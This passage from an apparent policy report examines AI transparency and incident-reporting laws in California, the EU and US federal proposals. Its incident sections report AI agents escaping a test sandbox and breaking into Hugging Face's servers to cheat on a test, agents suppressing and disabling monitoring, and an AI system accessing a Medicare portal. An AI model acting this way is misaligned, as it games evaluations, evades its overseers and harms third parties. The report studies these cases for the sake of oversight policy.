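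Large developers must also include the four summaries of risk assessments in their reports. The summaries are the most useful part for outsiders, but SB 53 does not specify how long or detailed they must be. A company could report that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, that the result was below its threshold and that one outside group took part, without publishing the questions, the scores or the outside group's conclusions. The law requires a report only when a model is released, so a company need not publish one for a model it uses only internally.

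Before SB 53, the leading companies were already publishing system cards, which can serve as transparency reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tested their main models extensively but gave limited detail about their methods, often too little for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outsiders evaluate a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the ability being tested. The summaries SB 53 requires would not close any of these gaps unless companies chose to write them in much more detail.

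### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index covers more than risk. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 questions about what it discloses. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, including data, computing and labor; 30 concern the model itself, its risks and its release; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to misuse. A company earns a point for each question on which it discloses enough information, whether or not that information reflects well on its conduct.

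The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public sources, with some help from AI agents. This process favors companies that cooperate, because a company preparing a report for the index can publish information it had not released before.

The average score on the index was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. DeepSeek, Meta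 and Alibaba publish their models' weights but averaged only 30, so publishing weights does not guarantee openness about the company.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions in 2025 and made several of them harder, which accounts for part of the fall from 58. New entrants such as xAI also pulled the average down, but six companies that had taken part in 2024 still lost 15.5 points on average, ranging from 2 points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported a training compute of 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

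The index has separate questions on the computing used for the final training run, the total computing used when experiments are included, and the cost of the model. Companies were especially secretive about computing and training data. SB 53 doesn't change that, since it requires almost none of the information in the first group of 34 questions. It matters more for the questions on risk thresholds, risk tests and outside evaluators, where the larger companies already published some information.

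Rishi Bommasani helped write both the index and the California Report, so the two are not independent arguments for transparency. The index's scores date from before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, so they are a baseline and do not measure compliance. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting on the 2025 edition in October.

### Summaries of training data

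California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their data sets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of the data sets, explain how the data sets serve the system's purpose, describe the types of data, and state when they collected and first used the data. They must also give the number of data points, though a general range is enough.

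The other topics are mostly yes-or-no questions about whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data, cleaned them or used synthetic data. A company that trained on much of the public internet could answer yes to nearly all of these without telling readers anything they had not guessed. The list of sources is therefore the most valuable part of the disclosure and the part companies most want to keep short.

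*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok model on one of her drawings. She might learn from a summary that xAI used a certain data set and when it collected the material, and she could then look for her drawing in that data set. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

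The EU's version is more structured. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, has three sections. The first covers general facts, including the size of the data in broad ranges, the second covers sources, and the third covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. For material collected from the web, the provider must list the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The illustrator could search this list for the website that hosts her work, though a small personal site would probably not appear. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, so the EU's rule has so far revealed little about older models.

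Companies have a financial reason to write these summaries badly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that penalties under the California law enforcing AB 2013 are capped at $2,500 per violation, and that a developer may rationally prefer this to exposing itself to copyright or privacy claims. A court might count violations in a way that multiplies the fine, but it would take 600,000 of them to reach the $1.5 billion for which Anthropic settled a single copyright case. A tougher fine would only partly correct this incentive as long as a truthful summary can help someone sue.

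### Redaction and the xAI lawsuit

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without undermining the reason for the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. Researchers can at least see that something is missing, and the state could later ask for the full text.

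These safeguards apply only to text that a company wrote and then redacted. The risk part of a transparency report consists of summaries, so a company can leave out a sensitive result from the start and have nothing to redact, explain or retain under this clause. The ban on false and misleading statements limits this, but an accurate summary can still omit what an expert would most want to know. If companies had to follow a set list of headings and write "withheld" beside any they left empty, readers could see such omissions.

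AB 2013 has no comparable clause for trade secrets, which is central to the dispute with xAI. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its data sets were valuable because they were not public. In January it asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports its constitutional arguments that the law was too vague and took its property without compensation. xAI also argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

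CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from a group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. The objection is fair for any single work, but a collection can be a trade secret even when every item in it is public, because a rival would benefit from knowing which items the company selected and in what proportions. AB 2013 does not expressly require developers to disclose the proportions, and it lets them give the size of the data in ranges.

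Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. On the free-speech claim, he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which AI model to use, and governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence what its models say by exposing supposedly biased data. The judge answered that the words xAI quoted about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) stresses that the ruling did not end the case. The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which is different from declaring the law constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026).

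xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom," according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reports. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, took the state's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control the information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can help people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so California can still enforce the law against xAI.

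The phrase "high-level summary" creates a difficulty for both sides. If the law allows a summary general enough to protect xAI's secrets, the summary will not help the illustrator much, but if it requires enough detail to help her, xAI has a better argument that it is losing something valuable. A victory for California would not settle the status of SB 53, because most of AB 2013's topics are matters of fact and SB 53's risk assessments are not.

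### Whether a legal minimum reduces disclosure

SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than it requires but does not reward them for it. Disclosing more also adds legal risk, because the state can penalize a company for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own framework. Lawyers might therefore advise companies to publish only what the law demands and to replace numbers with general language. The required minimum is also modest. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the less ambitious ones, which mirrored industry practice.

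Microsoft provides the clearest example of a company reducing a commitment to the legal minimum. It used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that the change was to align "with regulatory obligations." SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require a review once a year. The change to Microsoft's internal schedule is small, and the public may not have lost any information, but it is what critics of legal minimums would predict.

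The broader decline began too early for SB 53 to have caused it. Transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, and Google DeepMind removed its number a week before Governor Newsom signed the law. In Zhu's revisions from before January 2026, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 percent in those from after. Companies may have been preparing for regulation they saw coming, particularly in Europe, but competition and fear of lawsuits are at least as plausible. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave no company more than a C+ in its safety index and accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts," as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports. That finding does not separate the effect of the law from that of competition.

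Some evidence points the other way. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog, which SB 53 does not require. Meta added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, more than any other company in Zhu's study. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that did not, although more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

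On this evidence, legal minimums have probably not made companies less open overall, but they have not stopped companies from becoming less open. They help most with companies that would otherwise publish almost nothing, and least with those that already exceed the requirements. The risk that companies will cut back to the minimum is greatest for details such as numerical thresholds, which SB 53 allows but does not require. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring each new framework or transparency report to list what the developer disclosed last time but has now dropped.

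## What developers must tell regulators in private

Some safety information is useful to officials but would be dangerous to publish. If a company published every detail of how it monitors its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), an intruder or a misbehaving agent could use those details to evade the monitoring. SB 53 therefore requires developers to send certain records to California's Office of Emergency Services, and exempts those records from the state's public records law. According to the final text of the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these records may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

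The public gets much less information, and CalMatters (2025) noted that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility." From January 2027 the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregate form. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI. Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies, and the Office may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying them.

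| Record | Recipient | Timing | What officials could learn that the public could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of risk from internal use (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | How a company rates the dangers of models it has not released |
| Incident report (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Which company had the incident and what happened |
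| Technical documentation (EU) | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | On request | Compute, energy use, data sources and design choices |
| Commerce survey (proposed in 2024, abandoned) | US Commerce Department | Every quarter | Planned training runs, security of weights, test results |
| Registration (FRONTIER Act, proposed) | US Commerce Department | Before a large developer builds or runs a frontier model | Who owns the developer and whom to contact |

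### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that its developer uses only internally, so the confidential summary of catastrophic risk may be the only account of it that anyone outside the company sees. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers file these summaries through a secure portal, which also accepts incident reports from the public. New York will require similar quarterly summaries from January.

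An official could learn from a good summary that a company has a much stronger model than the one it sells, what its staff use that model for, and whether they think it could evade their controls. But SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain. It also leaves "internal use" undefined, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out. The natural meaning is that employees or agents use a model for the company's own work. It is less clear whether testing alone counts as use.

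The law also gives the Office no clear way to share the summaries with lawmakers. The Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. It may forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. The yearly report covers only incidents. The Office could presumably still warn the governor about an alarming summary, but legislators might never see the evidence they passed the law partly to obtain.

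### What a useful summary would contain

Because the laws say little about what developers must disclose, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists questions for them to answer. The questions cover any model that a company uses for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can use the same model. Earlier papers covered only models that a company keeps to itself. The broader scope is better for this purpose, since a released model that writes its successor's code can do as much damage as a secret one.

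| Category | Main questions | Benefits of disclosure | Risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models relate to released ones, and how much more can they do? How do they score on tests of AI research and programming? What share of internal computing do they use? | Shows the pace of progress inside the company | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to race; tests take a lot of work |
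| Usage | What tasks do the models do? How long do they work without human direction? What share of changes to the training software does a human expert review? | Shows how far an accident could spread | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
| Safety measures | What controls are in place? How has the company tried to break them? How do the models score on tests for unwanted behavior? | Gives evidence that controls work and lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers and exposes poor practice |
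| Governance | Which uses are banned? Who has access? How would staff respond to worrying behavior? How often does the company review its rules? | Shows whether the company could catch misuse by its own staff | Discourages self-scrutiny and lets a company excuse itself by citing weaker rivals |

For the computing question, a company would report the average share of its inference, meaning the computing it uses to run models, that went to its internal models over the previous month. A model that gets more computing for each task can do more than would be expected from its training compute, so a high share may indicate greater capability. A rising share may also mean that the company is automating its research. If the figure were public, though, competitors might speed up their own automation. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing a rough or normalized figure and giving the details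 to a regulator or an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

If a company discloses that an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of a released one, outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had and trace an undesirable trait from one generation to the next. But disclosing a model's origins could also reveal a new pre-training run long before release, so the paper proposes letting the company tell officials first and the public after a short delay. Disclosing test scores carries less commercial risk and can reveal a sudden jump in ability, although the strongest models may soon score too high on the suggested tests for the results to be useful.

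Answers about safety measures need the most protection, because the exact design of a monitoring system shows an attacker what to avoid. General methods for shaping a model's behavior reveal little that an attacker could use. The paper also has good evidence that showing outsiders such details is useful. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. On governance, Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for dangerous behavior before using it widely inside the company. An official could ask other companies whether they do the same.

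If a company won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would first ask about the behaviors it monitors and its planned responses, the gap between its internal and public models, its safety measures, and the share of training changes that human experts review. They chose these because the benefits are large and the burden is small. They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A report could be short if little had changed.

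The list would make California's summaries much more useful, but it has no direct question about how well a company isolates a model during testing, even though the July intrusion into Hugging Face began in a test. The paper also predicts that developers would have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that others can use against them later. This seems optimistic, because a record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the truth, and the same paper acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to confirm what the reports say.

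### The EU's technical documentation

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, what training was meant to optimise, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. It also covers where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned them, how long training took, how many operations it used, and the known or estimated energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also document its evaluation methods and results.

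A reader of the EU's public data summary might learn that a developer used a lot of web text. An official could learn from the technical documentation how the developer filtered that text and whether it tried to remove material on topics such as dangerous viruses. The Code of Practice also calls for a description of how companies use a model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models, which overlaps with the usage questions from Charnock and colleagues.

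Officials can use the energy figure as a rough check on the compute figure. As calculated earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. If a developer reported only 20 gigawatt-hours for that run, it would suggest that one of the two figures was wrong or that the chips were far more efficient than assumed here.

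Companies give the AI Office this documentation only on request, so the office has to know that a model exists and consider it worth examining before it will ask.

### The Commerce Department's survey and the proposed registry

The US government tried to collect similar information before any state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing or planning a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

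In September 2024 the department proposed turning this into a regular survey. Every quarter, a company would state whether it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or planned to do either within the next six months. A company that answered yes would receive a list of questions and have 30 days to reply. The questions would have covered its training activities, how it protected them from intruders, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, but not what any of this cost.

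President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. No enacted US law has replaced the survey's most distinctive feature, advance notice. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to tell anyone that it has started training a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act's registry would produce a public list of large frontier developers and give the Commerce Department a record of who ultimately owns each one. This would help officials reach the right person in an emergency or check a suspicion that a foreign investor controlled a laboratory. But it would not fill this gap, because registrations would contain nothing about compute, planned training runs or test results. The list would also omit developers in the lowest tier.

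### What compute and cost records would show

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips complete about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. After 23 days the total is about 8 × 10^25, and the developer will cross the American threshold in another six days. A regulator with a running total could contact the company beforehand and ask whether its framework and incident procedures were ready. A regulator without a running total would depend on the company to notice the crossing and report it.

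The same example shows that the timing of reports matters as much as their content. The run takes 29 days, so it could begin and end between two quarterly reports. To know when a large run is under way, a regulator needs developers either to give notice of their plans, as in the 2024 survey, or to report soon after a run begins or crosses a threshold. Among the rules in force, the EU's two-week notification comes closest to this.

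Itemised records would also show how a company's methods were changing. A developer might use 100 million chip-hours every quarter. In spring, 70 million go to pre-training, 20 million to experiments and 10 million to generating synthetic data. By autumn, pre-training and experiments use 25 million each, and synthetic data uses 50 million. A regulator who saw only the total would miss this change. With the breakdown, the regulator could see that the developer now relies much more on models to produce training material for other models, and might ask how the company checks that material for errors.

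A breakdown of spending would give regulators information that chip-hours leave out. If a company's spending on licensed data or outside experts rose sharply in one field, an official would learn which abilities the company was trying to improve. A doubled budget for experiments could also be an early sign of a larger training run. But no American office receives such a breakdown, and the EU's documentation covers compute but not spending.

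None of these records would show how dangerous a model is. A $10 million distilled model may be nearly as capable as the expensive model it was distilled from. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are if only one company removed instructions for making pathogens from its data. A large security budget also does not prove that the security works. The July test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have looked like ordinary evaluation work in a compute ledger. Officials can use compute and cost records to decide whom to question and when, but they need test results and incident reports to judge the danger.

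### Incident reports

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
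- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior.

Developers therefore don't have to report stolen weights until somebody gets hurt, even though an early report would be the most useful. SB 53's whistleblower provisions define the same term more broadly, to include thefts that cause only property damage. Lawmakers could close much of the gap by using that definition for incident reports too.

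A report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. That is enough to alert the state to an incident but not to explain it. Developers may add details later but don't have to. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and his colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks. They want the state to make sure it receives enough information on serious cases. The Office must review every report from a developer but can choose which reports from the public to review.

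Developers might not always have to report incidents to California. SB 53 lets the Office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require a report to the state. No such federal law exists yet. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, including unauthorized access to weights and loss of control, even when nobody is hurt.

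The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to health or property. This is sensible because an attack still spreading needs a faster response than damage already done.

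### Two incidents in 2026

In July, OpenAI was running a security test on experimental models with reduced safeguards. Its agents escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it. OpenAI announced its role five days later, on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

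Much less is public about the other incident, in which an AI system gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of it only months later.

| Rule | Recipient and deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Uncertain; by 5 August if it qualified | Probably no report |
| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
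| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, 5 days for a serious breach | Arguably, by 26 July | Possibly |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department, 72 hours | Probably, by 24 July | Probably, if the developer had lost control |

The dates in the table run from OpenAI's announcement, and would be slightly earlier if the company discovered its role before then.

**SB 53.** No death or injury from the Hugging Face intrusion is known. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused more than $1 billion in damage. That leaves only the law's clause on deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but escaping through a technical flaw isn't necessarily deception. OpenAI could also cite the exception for evaluations, though it fits badly because the company wasn't testing whether the agents would deceive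 it. If the agents did deceive the company, their conduct would probably show a higher catastrophic risk, since the law's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

OpenAI's own proposal suggests that California's law has a gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The July intrusion fits that description almost exactly.

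A less famous episode fits SB 53's wording better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, the Associated Press reports. If the agents did this through deception and the risk was high enough, SB 53 required OpenAI to file an incident report. The episode also belongs in a summary of risk from internal use.

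In the Medicare case, SB 53 required no report unless the system had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Access to health records can be a serious invasion of privacy, but it isn't a bodily injury and is very unlikely to cause $1 billion in property damage.

The EU's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach seems to fit both incidents, but there are two complications. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, whereas Charnock and colleagues note that the Code asks signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The harm in the Medicare case also occurred outside the EU, so a company could argue that it didn't have to report it to European officials.

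**Federal proposals.** The FRONTIER Act would handle the July intrusion best, because an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is out of its developer's control on any ordinary reading. Defining "loss of control" in the bill would remove the remaining doubt. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the intrusion because it excludes structured testing. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed reports on loss of control over autonomous agents and on failures of critical safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her proposal would probably cover both incidents.

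Any report OpenAI filed about the July incidents would be confidential, so nobody outside the company and the state government can tell whether it filed one. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sought more information through an investigative subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November. His office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, and that the complaint describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and notified the organizations affected.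 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents. Most of them may not have required a report under SB 53's definition, so a company could have followed the law and still left the state uninformed. A broader definition would cover more of them, but it would also mean more paperwork for an office that must review every developer's report.

Even a broader definition would not have guaranteed a prompt report on the Medicare portal. SB 53's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, and companies have sometimes learned of their agents' conduct from others. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A developer that keeps poor logs may never discover an incident, so the 15 days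 may never start. Monitoring during tests, as OpenAI proposes, would therefore do more to ensure prompt reports than a shorter deadline.

Australia might have heard nothing even if the developer had reported to California at once. SB 53 lets the Office pass an incident report to the federal government and to other state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to give notice of a serious breach, but the organisation can do so only once it knows about the intrusion.

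## How regulators can check what developers say

A regulator that receives a report on time still has to decide whether to rely on it. People often confuse four questions: whether the developer has made a statement at all, whether the statement is true, whether it is complete, and whether it shows that the model is safe. Each requires different evidence. The American laws now in force make the first question much easier to answer than the other three.

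### One test result

Suppose a developer reports that its new model correctly answered 12 percent of the questions on a test of dangerous biology, and that its framework sets the danger threshold at 20 percent. Anyone can confirm that the developer published this statement by visiting its website and saving a dated copy.

To confirm a developer's reported test result, a checker needs the questions, the exact version of the model and the test logs, or has to run the test again. The checker must also allow for chance. On a test of 100 questions, 12 correct answers are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 20 percent, so a score of 15 percent on a second run would not show that the developer had lied.

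A developer can report a test result truthfully but omit other relevant results. For example, it may have run the test three times and got 12 percent for the model as released, 19 percent when the model could search the web, and 34 percent after engineers had undone the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Publishing only the 12 percent leaves out the figure that matters most if somebody steals the weights. To find the other runs, an outsider would need to question staff and see a list of every test the company started, preferably one generated automatically by its software.

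All three results together would still not show that the model is safe. The test may poorly reflect what an attacker would need, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Better evidence would come from trials in which people attempt harmless versions of the task with and without the model, and from outsiders attacking the safeguards, though some uncertainty would remain.

| What someone wants to know | Evidence | Who could get it in California today |
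|---|---|---|
| Does the statement exist? | A dated copy | Anyone |
| Is it true? | Questions, logs, the tested version of the model | The attorney general, by subpoena; an outside evaluator, if the company agrees |
| Is it complete? | A full list of tests, interviews with staff | The attorney general, by subpoena; employees, in part |
| Is the model safe? | Trials with people, attacks on safeguards, evidence that the test predicts real harm | Nobody, with certainty |

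### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. In the example, a company that published the 12 percent and hid the 34 percent would have told the literal truth but might still have broken the law by misleading readers.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A customer who relied on a false report cannot sue under the act, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The ban on false reports therefore has little effect if the attorney general lacks the time or evidence to sue.

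Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to a California Assembly analysis. The exemption is defensible because estimates of catastrophic risk will often be wrong, and a company that feared a fine for every mistake would publish as little as possible. But the state must now show what the company's staff knew, and the proof is usually in internal documents.

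SB 53 penalizes only the company. A draft of the earlier SB 1047 would have widened the crime of perjury, according to the California Legislature's summary. An executive who could be prosecuted for a false filing has a personal reason to ask for the test logs before signing.

### Employees who report

Employees are the people most likely to know about an unpublished test. SB 53 protects them if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act does not include journalists or outside researchers among the recipients it lists.

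SB 53's whistleblower protection covers safety staff, and lawmakers removed contractors from it late in the legislative process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' objections to these changes. The changes matter because a data engineer or a hired tester could easily be the one who notices a missing result. Other California laws, which SB 53 leaves in place, may still protect such a person.

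If a company punishes an employee for reporting, the employee can sue. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, explains that once the employee shows a violation on the balance of probabilities, the company must prove it had independent and legitimate reasons for the punishment. But the remedies are weak. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), an employee who wins can get only an injunction and attorneys' fees.

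The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Copying that formula into SB 53 would not help much, because 30 percent of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, which is small next to the shares a senior AI researcher might give up by leaving. Protection for contractors and damages for lost pay would probably help more.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymized information about employees' disclosures, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, but it would let members of the public submit incident reports.

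### Audits and verification bodies

An auditor can look for missing results without waiting for a tip. California lawmakers have twice come close to requiring audits. A version of SB 1047 would have required developers to give the attorney general an unredacted audit report on request, according to the Legislature's summary. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but an amendment removed the requirement.

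Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, starting in 2028. The delay gives auditors time to develop methods and hire people. It also gives the largest American developers another year of releases before any state requires them to open their records to an outside auditor.

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that CIO Dive describes as a framework for outside evaluation. SB 813 sets out how private verification organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an evaluator.

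In the example, a large developer's yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act would check whether the company ran the biology test its framework promised and recorded the result correctly. A very large developer's licensed verifier would assess risks continually, and could ask whether the test and the 20 percent threshold made sense. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Department, which could then use its emergency power.

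Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, objects that overseeing AI may be impossible and too expensive, and that laws of this kind become outdated almost immediately. The risk of becoming outdated is a stronger argument against writing tests into a statute than against licensing verifiers, who can change their tests as models change. Expense is a more serious problem because few people outside the leading companies can evaluate frontier models well, and those companies can usually pay them more.

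An evaluator's access matters as much as their skill. An evaluator who receives only a finished model and a few weeks can check some of a company's results but cannot tell which ones it left out. Outside evaluators of frontier models still rarely use the kind of internal records that auditors in other industries routinely see.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can go further than any American state. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, and demand that a provider reduce a risk. Its spokesman said in September that it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission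 can evaluate models before release. In the example, officials could ask for the test logs, fine the company for a misleading answer, and then run the biology test themselves.

The Commission used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the Commission made the requests public.

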